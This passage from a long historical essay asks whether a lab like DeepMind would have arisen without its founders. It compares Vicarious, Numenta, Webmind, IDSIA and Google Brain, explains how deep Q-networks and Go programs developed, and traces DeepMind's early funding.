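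That lead lasted about a year. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), another group trained a fairly ordinary deep network on the 500 reCAPTCHA pictures that Vicarious had set aside for training and tested it on the other 5,000. It did 20% better than the Recursive Cortical Network, even though the group used a stricter test that required correct capitalization. The group added altered copies of the training pictures, which also trains a network to ignore certain differences but is much easier than designing a new kind of model. Vicarious wanted a model that could do many things with the same picture, and the comparison covers only one task, but it was the task Vicarious had chosen to show off.

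By then the company was turning to industrial robots. Vicarious called AGI "the finish line" on its website and planned to start with factory work, as Amazon had started with books. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought the business. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* reports that Phoenix and a team of engineers went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind's researchers. Vicarious had raised about $250 million in total, less than DeepMind lost in 2017.

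The gap in spending makes it harder to tell why DeepMind pulled ahead of Vicarious. Vicarious may have chosen the wrong method, or DeepMind may have pulled ahead because Google funded it. Google's money explains the years after January 2014 well but the years before poorly, since neither company had a wealthy owner then and Vicarious may well have been better funded. In that earlier period DeepMind produced the result that made it famous, and Google bought DeepMind rather than Vicarious, even though Vicarious's office was a short drive from Google.

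Without DeepMind, Vicarious would have been the most prominent private company trying to build AGI in 2013, and might have attracted some of the people and money that went to DeepMind. It shared DeepMind's aim and had investors in common with it, but it would probably not have become a similar lab soon. It had good reasons to change course after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and again after DeepMind's Atari result, yet in 2017 it was still arguing that deep learning was the wrong approach. DeepMind's founders needed stubbornness to get through the months when their program could not win a point at Pong. Vicarious's founders seem to have been just as stubborn, but about a method that did not become dominant in the field.

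### Older attempts: Numenta, Webmind and IDSIA

Numenta, where George had worked before, was founded in 2005, five years before DeepMind. Its founders were Jeff Hawkins, who made his fortune with the PalmPilot handheld computer; Donna Dubinsky, his business partner at Palm; and George, then at Stanford. Hawkins had argued in his book *On Intelligence* (2004) that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, uses one basic procedure for everything from vision to language. Numenta set out to turn that procedure into software, which it called hierarchical temporal memory. VentureBeat credits George with the concept, though the theory behind it came from Hawkins's book.

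In hierarchical temporal memory, each unit in a layer learns which patterns tend to follow one another. When it recognises a sequence, it passes a name for the whole sequence up to the next layer, which looks for sequences of those names. Predictions travel back down, allowing the system to detect unexpected events. Hawkins had enough money to be patient, but Numenta stayed small, and the first product it sold detected unusual patterns in streams of business data. Hawkins was also more interested in explaining the neocortex than in building an artificial person, so Numenta's goal overlaps with AGI but isn't quite the same.

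Ben Goertzel pursued general AI without any such reservation. In 1997 he started a company in New York, later called Webmind, to build a thinking machine. At its height it employed more than a hundred people, including Shane Legg. Webmind worked on products such as software for predicting financial markets to bring in revenue, but it went bankrupt in 2001 after the dot-com crash cut off its funding. Goertzel carried on with a small consultancy called Novamente, and in 2008 he launched OpenCog, a free software project that combined logical reasoning with programs that evolve by variation and selection. That year he also helped start an annual conference on AGI.

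Webmind was a rare case of an AGI company with substantial funding a decade before DeepMind. It shows that investors would sometimes back the idea, but only while they felt rich. It also suggests why Legg might have been wary when Hassabis told him they needed a company. Goertzel never again had nearly as many staff before 2014, and few leading machine learning researchers took part in his projects.

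IDSIA, a public research institute near Lugano in Switzerland where Legg did his doctorate, was probably the closest to DeepMind in people and ideas. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its directors, has said for decades that he wants to build a machine cleverer than himself and then retire. Marcus Hutter, Legg's supervisor, worked there on a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that learns to maximise its reward in any environment it could meet. Schmidhuber's students worked on neural networks and reinforcement learning, often combining the two. Two of the seven researchers who wrote DeepMind's Atari paper, Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, had trained at IDSIA.

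IDSIA therefore had the goal and much of the method, and it had trained people DeepMind later hired. But it lacked the private money to hire fifty researchers and have them work on games for five years. Public grants paid for most of its work, which meant writing proposals, working to fixed terms, and losing doctoral students when they finished.

Schmidhuber helped found a company, NNAISENSE, in 2014. Its stated aim was general-purpose AI, but it took on industrial projects for firms such as Audi. This may be a sign that Lugano would have produced a company sooner or later, though Google's purchase of DeepMind that same year may have encouraged its founding. NNAISENSE also lacked DeepMind's money and freedom from customers.

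### Google before the purchase

Google had far more money and computing power than any of these ventures, and its co-founder Larry Page had been talking about AI since the company was two years old. In October 2000 he told an interviewer for the Academy of Achievement that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, because a perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web. He added that Google was nowhere near that. The writer Kevin Kelly recalls Page telling him at a party in about 2002 that Google was really making an AI, but Kelly published the story more than a decade later, when it reflected well on both men's foresight.

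Page's February 2007 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science is better evidence. He said that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that it was not as far off as people thought. He argued that the program for a mind could not be very complicated, because human DNA takes up only about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than a modern operating system. He thought the hard part was probably the amount of computation.

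So at least three years before DeepMind existed, a co-founder of Google, one of the richest companies in the world, believed that AI was within reach and that computing power was the main obstacle. Google had more computing power than almost anyone, yet it did not open an AGI lab in 2007 or in 2010. This counts against the view that such labs appear as soon as somebody has the belief and the money. Google may have been waiting for better hardware and algorithms, but Hassabis faced the same limits and started DeepMind anyway.

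Google Brain began as a side project in early 2011. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who consulted for Google, in a company kitchen. Ng told him about Project Marvin, an experiment with neural networks that he had recently helped set up inside Google X, the company's secretive lab for long-range ideas. Dean gave it the fifth of his time that Google let employees spend outside their main job. He brought in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, and by that summer engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

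Ng came to it with something like an AGI researcher's hopes. Around 2006 he had come across the theory that human intelligence rests on a single learning algorithm. The best-known evidence is a 1992 experiment in which scientists rerouted nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to see. Ng (2013) used the result in lecture slides under the heading "The 'one learning algorithm' hypothesis". He told Hernandez (2013), in *The Man Behind the Google Brain*, that the theory made him feel for the first time that he might make progress on "a small part of the AI dream within our lifetime".

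This is essentially Hawkins's idea, which George took with him from Numenta to Vicarious. In 2020, George and colleagues still relied on the uniformity of the neocortex to argue that a common set of principles for general intelligence must exist. The belief that the brain runs on one procedure, which somebody might copy, was therefore common among ambitious researchers in California by 2010, and not confined to London.

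The group's first famous experiment tested how much a neural network would improve from size alone. Dean and Ng (2012) explain in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* that most networks in use at the time had between one and ten million connections. They built one with more than a billion and spread the work over 16,000 processor cores. For a week they trained it on unlabeled still images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats. On a standard test of image classification, the network improved on the best previous accuracy by 70% in relative terms.

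But the two men presented the project as a way to improve products. They wrote about speech recognition and spam filters, and hoped the work would one day make everyday tools "work better, faster and smarter". X's *Brain*, the lab's own account, gives the same aim. Ng doubted that bigger networks would be enough. In June 2012, his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet", as quoted in History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers*.

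Lewis-Kraus gives a grander account, in which Google founded the group on the principle that neural networks might develop something like human flexibility. He was writing in 2016, after Google had bought DeepMind and Pichai had declared that the company would be "A.I. first", so Dean and Ng's 2012 post is a safer guide to the group's purpose. Little of the group's work in those years seems to have been about AGI. It still had fewer than ten people when it moved out of X in 2012, and it worked on recognising speech and images, not on agents that learn by trial and error. The work paid off quickly, and the head of Google X once said that Brain had covered the whole lab's costs.

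By then Ng, the member who had talked most about the AI dream, was leaving. Geoffrey Hinton arrived that summer, officially as an intern because he wanted to leave his post in Toronto for only three months. In 2013 Google hired him and two of his students permanently. So a year before DeepMind's sale, Google had several of the world's best deep learning researchers, and it had hired them for reasons unrelated to DeepMind.

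Google had also hired Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. That July, he had met Page to discuss a draft of his book *How to Create a Mind*, which argues, like Hawkins, that the neocortex repeats one simple unit millions of times. According to Robert Hof's account in *MIT Technology Review* in spring 2013, Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build a truly intelligent computer based on this idea. They concluded that it would need Google's data and computing power, and Page gave him a job instead.

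This is the clearest sign that Page's interest in general intelligence was real and did not depend on DeepMind. But although Kurzweil had wanted to found an AGI company, his team worked on understanding language and later helped build, among other things, the Gmail feature that suggests short replies. That is roughly what one would expect from David Manheim's story of AI without AGI labs.

### How the candidates compare

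The table scores each candidate, as it stood before January 2014, on the four features of a DeepMind-like lab.

| | AGI as stated goal | Learning agents as main method | Private money without near-term products | Concentrated team of leading researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vicarious | Yes | No, mainly vision | Yes | Partly, small |
| Numenta | Partly | No | Partly, soon sold products | No |
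| Goertzel's ventures | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| IDSIA | Yes, in some groups | Yes, in some groups | No | Partly, mostly students |
| Google Brain | No | No | Partly, served Google's products | Yes, but only from 2013 |

A stated goal of AGI is the most common feature in the table, partly because people who wanted AGI are the obvious candidates for rivals to DeepMind. The goal was very rare among AI groups in general, and hundreds of university departments would have a "no" in that column. The table does show that people who had the goal usually lacked something else.

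The rarest feature was a concentrated team of leading deep learning researchers. Lewis-Kraus writes that in the five years before 2011 the number of academics working on neural networks had grown from a handful to a few dozen. Employers therefore had few people to choose from. Only DeepMind and Google assembled such a team, and Google did not ask its team to build AGI.

DeepMind's early team probably looks more exceptional in hindsight than it was. Many of its first recruits were young and not yet well known, and we call them leading researchers largely because of what they did at DeepMind. If Vicarious's Recursive Cortical Network had become the dominant approach, the Vicarious staff would look extraordinarily talented. It seems fairer to say that DeepMind hired unusually many people who went on to do well, which may reflect its founders' skill or luck.

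Some of these missing features would also have been easier to supply than others. IDSIA needed a patron, and one rich admirer could have changed its position in a month, although Schmidhuber had been looking for support since the 1990s. Vicarious would have had to give up its founders' central scientific belief. Google needed only a decision from Page, who already wanted AI and could pay for any team he liked. He could have given Brain a broader mission and hired specialists in reinforcement learning. A substitute for DeepMind was therefore most likely to appear at Google, though it would have started inside a company with products to improve. We can't know whether Page would have made that decision, because he got the same thing by buying DeepMind in January 2014.

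### The attempts that left no trace

Any list like this one suffers from survivorship bias, because failed efforts tend to disappear from the record. Vicarious is easy to find because it had famous investors, and Webmind because Goertzel writes a great deal. Three people who spent 2011 trying to build AGI in a spare room and then took ordinary jobs would have left almost no trace. Kurzweil's planned company is known only from an anecdote, because Page hired him before he could start it.

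There may have been quite a few such attempts. In a 2017 survey, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries, most of them little known even within the field. Some had begun after Google bought DeepMind, so the number in 2010 was presumably lower, although a survey of this kind also tends to miss projects that have closed.

Forgotten attempts to build general AI only modestly strengthen the case that a lab like DeepMind would have appeared without its founders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five candidates in the table had a 5% chance of growing into such a lab within a few years. The expected number of substitutes, the λ in the formula for multiple discovery, is then 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which gives a 22% chance of at least one. Adding twenty unknown attempts with a 1% chance each raises λ to 0.45 and the chance to 36%. The unknown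 attempts would have to be as strong as the known ones to make a substitute likely, but strong attempts, with money and good researchers, are the most likely to leave a record.

The formula also treats the attempts as independent, but they were connected. Thiel funded both Vicarious and DeepMind, one of Vicarious's founders had trained at Numenta, and Legg had worked for Goertzel and studied at IDSIA. If one attempt had failed for lack of interest in AGI, the others would probably have struggled too, so the true chance of at least one success is somewhat lower than the formula gives. Google is the main exception, because its money came from advertising and its interest in AI came from Page.

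## Whether deep reinforcement learning would have arrived without DeepMind

DeepMind's first famous program, a deep Q-network (DQN) that learned to play Atari games, combined ideas that other researchers had published years earlier. Google engineers examined its code before Google bought DeepMind. If other groups were about to build something similar, the founders mainly gathered good people around a method that would have arrived without them. Otherwise, they may have changed the science as well as the industry.

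Publication dates are fairly good evidence of whether deep reinforcement learning would have arrived without DeepMind. A rival result published before DeepMind's shows what people could do without it, whereas a later one may have relied on DeepMind's papers. Because a group may finish its work months before publishing, it also helps to check whose papers it cites.

### How a deep Q-network learns

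A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. In an Atari game, the situation is roughly what is on the screen, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is any change in the score. An agent with accurate Q-values can play well just by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1, written γ (gamma). DeepMind used 0.99 in its 2015 version, so a point 100 steps away was worth about 0.37 of an immediate point.

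The agent begins with random guesses and improves them by comparing each guess with the next. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It can now make a better estimate of what the action was worth:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the update target, which adds the reward the agent has just received, r, to the discounted value of the best action, a′, that it could take next. The target is usually a better estimate than the old one because it includes a reward the agent actually received. If the game has just ended, there is no next action, so the target is r.

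Suppose the ball in Pong is coming towards the agent's bat, and the agent estimates the value of moving up at 0.50. It moves up and nobody scores, so the reward is 0. In the new situation, its estimates are 0.80 for moving up again, 0.60 for staying still and −0.30 for moving down. The target is the reward plus the highest of these estimates, discounted by 0.99, which gives 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The old estimate was therefore 0.292 too low. The agent closes only part of this gap, because any single experience may be misleading. If it closes a tenth, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.0292 = 0.5292. Situations that lead to this one will then have slightly higher targets. Over many rounds, credit for a point spreads back to the moves that set it up.

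An agent that kept its Q-values in a table could update one without changing the others. A neural network computes all its Q-values from shared weights, so when training adjusts those weights to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate, its estimates for similar situations also change. This is useful because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. But raising the estimate for one situation often raises the estimate for the next, which raises the target, and both can keep rising until they are meaningless.

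DeepMind used a convolutional network, the kind that had won the 2012 image contest. It slides small filters across the picture, each detecting the same pattern everywhere, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize a ball separately in each part of the screen. The researchers shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed in the last four frames together to show which way things were moving. The network had two layers of filters, followed by a layer of 256 units and one output for each joystick action. It computed the Q-values for all the actions in a single pass, whereas some earlier networks took the action as an input and had to run once for each one.

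DeepMind used experience replay to keep the estimates from diverging. The agent stores what happens at each step (the situation, action, reward and next situation) in a memory of the last million frames, and trains on random batches of 32 from that memory. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an agent that trained on them in order would learn little from each. It could also get stuck in a loop. For example, if it currently prefers moving left, it will see almost only the left of the screen and neglect the rest in training. Random batches mix recent and older play, and the agent can learn from each experience many times.

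### What it achieved

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on seven games. They trained a new network for each game but kept the design and nearly all the settings the same. The table gives DQN's average scores alongside those of the best earlier learning program and a skilled human who had practised each game for about two hours.

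| Game | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN outscored the human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It did much worse than the human at games that reward long-term planning, such as Seaquest, where the human scored sixteen times as much. But DQN beat earlier learning programs on all seven games with only the pixels as input, while those programs relied on features that people had designed for Atari screens.

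The fuller version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and reported results on 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. It trained on 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, compared with 10 million in 2013. It also took its training targets from a second network, a copy of the first that stayed fixed for a while, so the targets no longer changed with every update.

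*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that switching off experience replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance". Anyone else who tried to combine a large neural network with Q-learning would probably have had to find replay or another way to fix the resulting instability.

### Where the parts came from

DQN's earliest predecessor is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, using a neural network with one hidden layer to estimate how good each position was, and it played at about the level of the best humans. The 2013 DQN paper takes TD-Gammon as a starting point and raises the question of what two decades of better hardware might add.

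Those two decades passed because TD-Gammon seemed to be a fluke. Other researchers tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers with less success, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed that the method's estimates could diverge when a neural network produced them. Most of the field turned to simpler linear methods, which add up weighted features and have better guarantees. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the instability of neural networks in reinforcement learning as well known before DQN.

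Experience replay is nearly as old as TD-Gammon. Long-Ji Lin used it with Q-learning and a small neural network in the early 1990s to train simulated robots. But Lin's network received a short description of the robot's situation rather than a picture.

Martin Riedmiller, who later led a machine learning group at the University of Freiburg, came closest. In 2005 he introduced neural fitted Q iteration, which stores a collection of experiences, calculates a target for each one with the formula above, and trains a network to match them all. It then calculates new targets and trains again. Training is fairly stable because the targets stay fixed during each round. In 2015 DeepMind used a second network to do much the same thing. But every round of Riedmiller's method goes through the whole collection, and the *Nature* paper says the method was too inefficient for large networks because it trained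 them afresh hundreds of times.

In 2010 Riedmiller and Sascha Lange applied neural fitted Q iteration to images. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. They then used those numbers as the input for Q iteration and solved simple real-world control tasks from camera images alone, three years before DQN.

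DeepMind's main improvement on this was to train the whole network together. Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, with no information about which parts mattered for the task. In a game like Breakout, an autoencoder might reproduce the large coloured wall well but leave out the ball, which covers only a few pixels. In DQN, the rewards shaped every layer, so the network could learn to detect the ball because doing so led to points.

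*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software from the University of Alberta that turned Atari games into standard problems for learning programs. Yavar Naddaf had begun testing programs on Atari games by 2010. The group tried several methods on 55 games, tuning them on five and testing them on the other fifty. Their learning programs did better than very simple strategies, such as pressing buttons at random, on 40 of the 55.

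The Alberta group chose Atari for much the same reason DeepMind did. They wanted to measure "general competency", meaning skill across many tasks without special preparation for each. Their paper cites Shane Legg's thesis among attempts to define "big" artificial intelligence. They thought success across the Atari games was achievable fairly soon but would need new breakthroughs. DeepMind supplied one of those breakthroughs about seventeen months later, but the university group had already set the challenge and released the software for free.

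The other recent ingredient was AlexNet. Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind used its code to run their network on graphics chips, and cropped the Atari screens to a square because the code required square images.

Everything in this list came before DQN and owed nothing to DeepMind. That is good evidence that other people could have built DQN, though it doesn't show that they would have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that several conditions came together by 2013, and that the breakthrough took more than replacing a table with a neural network, because earlier attempts to do that had been unstable. This seems right. But if the conditions came together only in 2012, other groups had little more than a year to use them before DeepMind published, so it is not very surprising that they didn't.

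### Other programs that learned from images in 2013

At least two groups published work with a similar goal before DQN appeared in December 2013. Both used neuroevolution, which tests a population of neural networks, keeps those that score best and makes altered copies of them. This method never estimates Q-values, so it avoids the problem of runaway Q-values.

Jan Koutník and colleagues at IDSIA evolved a neural network that drove a car in a racing simulator using images as input. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that the network had more than a million weights, far too many for evolution to adjust one at a time. The group instead evolved a much smaller set of numbers, which a formula expanded into the full set of weights. They presented the work in the summer of 2013, several months before DQN, so it passes the test of independence, although it covered one task rather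 than a range of games.

By 2013 the goal of learning to act from pixels was at least seven years old. *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing*, from about 2006, describes early attempts to evolve a driver that took a 400 by 300 picture of the track as its input.

At the University of Texas at Austin, Matthew Hausknecht, Risto Miikkulainen and Peter Stone evolved networks to play Atari games on the Alberta software. DeepMind compares DQN with their results. In their best single games of Space Invaders, the strongest Texas program scored 1,720 and DQN scored 1,075. Space Invaders was the only one of the seven games on which DQN failed to beat every earlier method. But the Texas program relied on a hand-built detector to locate objects on the screen. Mnih and colleagues also point out that evolution tended to find one exact sequence of moves that worked, which might fail if the game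 changed slightly.

Given these two projects, somebody would very likely have had a program playing video games from images by the middle of the decade. The projects are weaker evidence that this program would have been as good as DQN. Neuroevolution uses only the final score of each complete game, while Q-learning uses a correction from every step, and this difference usually matters more as networks grow. Without DeepMind, researchers might have spent a few years pushing neuroevolution further before returning to Q-learning.

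### The same test applied to Go

Go was too hard for the methods that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. A player has hundreds of legal moves, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. By 2014 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of quick simulated games from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have gone well so far. These programs played as well as strong amateurs.

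In December 2014 two groups independently showed that a deep network could choose good Go moves without any search. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained an eight-layer network at the University of Edinburgh to predict expert players' moves. It correctly predicted 41% of moves in professional games and 44% in games from an internet server. It won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go, a well-known older program, and about one in eight against Fuego, a strong search program.

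Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did the same thing with twelve layers. Chris Maddison was at the University of Toronto, and his three co-authors were at DeepMind and Google Brain. Their network predicted 55% of moves, about as many as a very strong amateur, and won 97% of its games against GNU Go. The four researchers say in a footnote that they learned of the Edinburgh work only after finishing their own.

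This is a clear case of independent discovery. Clark and Storkey don't cite any DeepMind paper, but they do cite a 2008 project in which Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair, then in Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto, predicted about a third of expert moves with a much smaller network. Sutskever was also one of Maddison's co-authors, so both groups were building on the same earlier work from Toronto. Trying a larger network was the obvious next step once AlexNet had shown the value of size.

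Both programs learned by copying human players and did not use reinforcement learning. But Clark and Storkey, at Edinburgh, wrote that "the most obvious next step" was to join such a network to a tree search, so that the search would waste less time on bad moves. AlphaGo did this, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. DeepMind also had the network improve by playing against itself and trained another network to judge who was winning. Clark and Storkey's published plan would have led other people to AlphaGo's combination of a network and a tree search.

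Facebook's program, Darkforest, shows how far a small team could get with this plan. Its developers began work in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a twelve-layer network on four graphics chips for around two weeks. Training it to predict the next three moves instead of only the next one made it a much better player, although it was hardly any better at predicting the next move. On an internet server where amateur ranks stop at 7 dan, it reached 3 dan without search and 5 dan with search. Darkforest was then about as good as any Go program except AlphaGo.

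Darkforest was not independent of DeepMind's work, because Tian and Zhu say they were extending the two papers from December 2014. But one of those papers came from Edinburgh, so Facebook could have started from that paper if DeepMind had never existed. Without AlphaGo, strong amateur programs would probably have appeared at about the same time, and programs of professional strength would have taken longer. Darkforest had no counterpart to AlphaGo's training by self-play, and its developers didn't say they were planning one.

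The last case is harder to classify. In May 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber of University College London published a method called Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search acts as the expert, and a fast neural network acts as an apprentice that learns to imitate the expert's choices. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to guide its search, and so finds better moves for the apprentice to copy. Their program learned the board game Hex without human examples. It won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier version of the leading Hex program, when both did the same number of simulations per move.

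That October DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used essentially the same loop to learn Go without human games. Anthony and colleagues call it "an independently developed version" of their method. Their first paper came out before the AlphaGo Zero paper but after DeepMind had submitted that paper to a journal, so neither group can have copied the other's publication. But Anthony's group had read DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo and took several techniques from it, including the use of a second network to judge positions. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, also taught at their university.

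So two groups discovered the loop independently, but both started from AlphaGo. That suggests the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero was fairly easy for experts to see. It is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had built AlphaGo.

### The people DeepMind hired

The seven people who wrote the 2013 Atari paper had come to DeepMind from only a few places. Volodymyr Mnih had just finished a doctorate at Toronto, where Hinton taught. Koray Kavukcuoglu had worked with Yann LeCun in New York. Silver had studied at Alberta with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra had trained at IDSIA, and Graves had then worked with Hinton. Riedmiller, whose method was the closest predecessor of DQN, also worked on the paper. By the 2015 paper, DeepMind had also hired Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, two of the four people who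 had created the Atari test suite.

Nobody outside DeepMind published a close equivalent of DQN before December 2013, but DeepMind had hired several of the people most likely to do so. This hiring makes the case for the founders' importance look stronger than it is. The people hired are good candidates for Merton's hidden second researchers, and many of them co-wrote DeepMind's papers.

Without DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu might have joined LeCun's laboratory at Facebook, and Mnih might have followed Hinton to Google. Riedmiller would presumably have stayed in Freiburg and Silver in London, while Bellemare and Veness would have kept working on Atari at Alberta or a similar place. The deep learning specialists would then have been mostly at companies that wanted them to work on images and speech, while the reinforcement learning specialists were at universities with less computing power. DeepMind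 brought the two groups together, and its founders deserve some credit for seeing in 2010 that the two fields should be combined.

Reinforcement learning and deep learning already overlapped somewhat. Mnih had studied at a leading center for each, taking a master's degree at Alberta before moving to Toronto. In 2012 Silver, then at University College London, published work with Nicolas Heess and Yee Whye Teh on reinforcement learning with a different kind of neural network from the one DeepMind later used. A doctoral student in either subject could also have downloaded AlexNet's code and the Atari software in 2013 and tried to combine them. Most such attempts would have failed for a while, as DeepMind's did, but a remedy for the instability had been published twenty years earlier.

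To illustrate the possible delay with invented numbers, suppose that without DeepMind, three groups could each have produced something like DQN from the end of 2013, each with a one in four chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that none had succeeded after two years would be 0.75⁶, or about 18%. If each group's annual chance were only one in ten, that figure would be 53%, and the typical delay would be a little over two years. Shared doubts about neural networks could have held back all three groups and made the delay longer. Still, a typical delay of five years for the algorithm requires quite pessimistic assumptions.

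A similar algorithm from Freiburg or Alberta might have attracted less attention. According to the 2017 survey, DQN "ignited the field", but it had the help of a *Nature* paper and a famous owner. Lange and Riedmiller had shown in 2010 that a machine could learn to control things from camera images, but their work did not start a rush of research. Reinforcement learning now also helps train language models, but it might have remained a specialty for longer without a company whose whole reputation depended on it.

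### The computing budget and the long programme

The 2013 experiment needed little computing power. DeepMind's researchers report that 50,000 training updates took about half an hour. A university group with a few graphics chips could have run the same tests, though perhaps not as many failed versions of them. By 2015 computing power was becoming a constraint, even though DeepMind now belonged to Google. Mnih and colleagues say they did not search systematically for the best settings because that would have taken too much computation.

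In Go, DeepMind already had far more computing power than the universities. Clark and Storkey, at Edinburgh, trained their best network for about four days on one graphics chip. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so they could have trained the network on eight versions of every position. That would have taken almost a month, so they built the symmetry into the network instead. Maddison and colleagues had fifty graphics chips and used all eight versions, which made much of the Edinburgh group's ingenuity unnecessary. Maddison's group also tested a form of built-in symmetry and found that it helped small networks but made no difference to larger ones.

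Greater size explains much, but not all, of the difference in results. In Maddison's tests, a small three-layer network won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while the full twelve-layer network won 97%. The Edinburgh network also had less information, because its designers left the most recent moves out of its input. They worried it would learn to play near the last stone without understanding the position.

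Anthony and colleagues estimate that in 2017 AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex program did. The three of them, working at a university, had found the same method at about the same time, but they could demonstrate it only on a small board, in a game that few people play. If nobody had been willing to pay for the larger version, only specialists would have known about the method.

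DeepMind also kept many of the same people together for years. Silver worked on the Atari paper in 2013, the first Go network in 2014, and then AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. At a university, the doctoral students who wrote the code would have graduated partway through and taken much of their experience with them. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, credits the revival of AI to "breakthroughs like DQN and AlphaGo" and to advances at other labs. The founders' contribution is probably easier to see in the whole series of projects than in any one of them. Several groups could have written the DQN paper, but it is hard to name another that would have followed it with four years of increasingly expensive work on games.

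Facebook could have afforded a large Go project, but when it took up the game in 2015, it put only two researchers and four graphics chips on its main program. In 2018, after AlphaGo Zero, a Facebook team that included Yuandong Tian, one of those two researchers, rebuilt DeepMind's method and used about 2,000 chips to train a program with it. Facebook's researchers had understood the earlier papers, but the company spent heavily on the idea only after DeepMind had shown that it worked.

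## Whether the early money could have come from elsewhere

For its first three years DeepMind paid researchers to work on a problem with no product in sight, so it needed investors who would accept that. If only one or two people in the world were willing, DeepMind depended on them almost as much as on its founders, but if there were dozens, it hardly matters which of them invested. The first investment, in 2010, was small and very hard to find. The later rounds were much larger, but by then DeepMind had a team and well-known backers, so whether other investors could have provided the money has to be considered separately for the first investment and the later rounds.

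### Who paid, and when

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel around the time of the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hassabis had about a minute with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about bishops and knights, which players value about equally although they move differently. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he later told the New York Times, according to Business Insider. Thiel agreed to see him again the next day, with Legg and Suleyman.

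Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives £1.4 million, which was the same sum at the exchange rate of late 2010. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund, Thiel's firm, paid $2 million for half the company, which is probably the same deal with the figure rounded. Investors in a first round more often take between a fifth and a third, and founders with several offers do not usually sell half of their company for about $2 million.

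At Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, Luke Nosek was the keenest to invest in DeepMind. Nosek, an old colleague of Thiel's from PayPal, had pushed the firm into a big investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. The other partners disliked backing a company in London, and Thiel at first wanted DeepMind to move to California. Nosek promised to fly to London for the board meetings, and Mallaby credits him with getting the deal through.

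The other famous backers came later. Solina Chau, who ran Horizons Ventures for Li Ka-shing, met Hassabis only in 2012, and Musk invested around that time.

Jaan Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. Those who blame the AI safety movement for starting the AI race sometimes write that Thiel and Tallinn funded DeepMind, as if the two had launched it together, but Tallinn has corrected this himself. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the highest reported sale price, $650 million, that stake was worth about $6.5 million, so he put in less than that unless he lost money on DeepMind.

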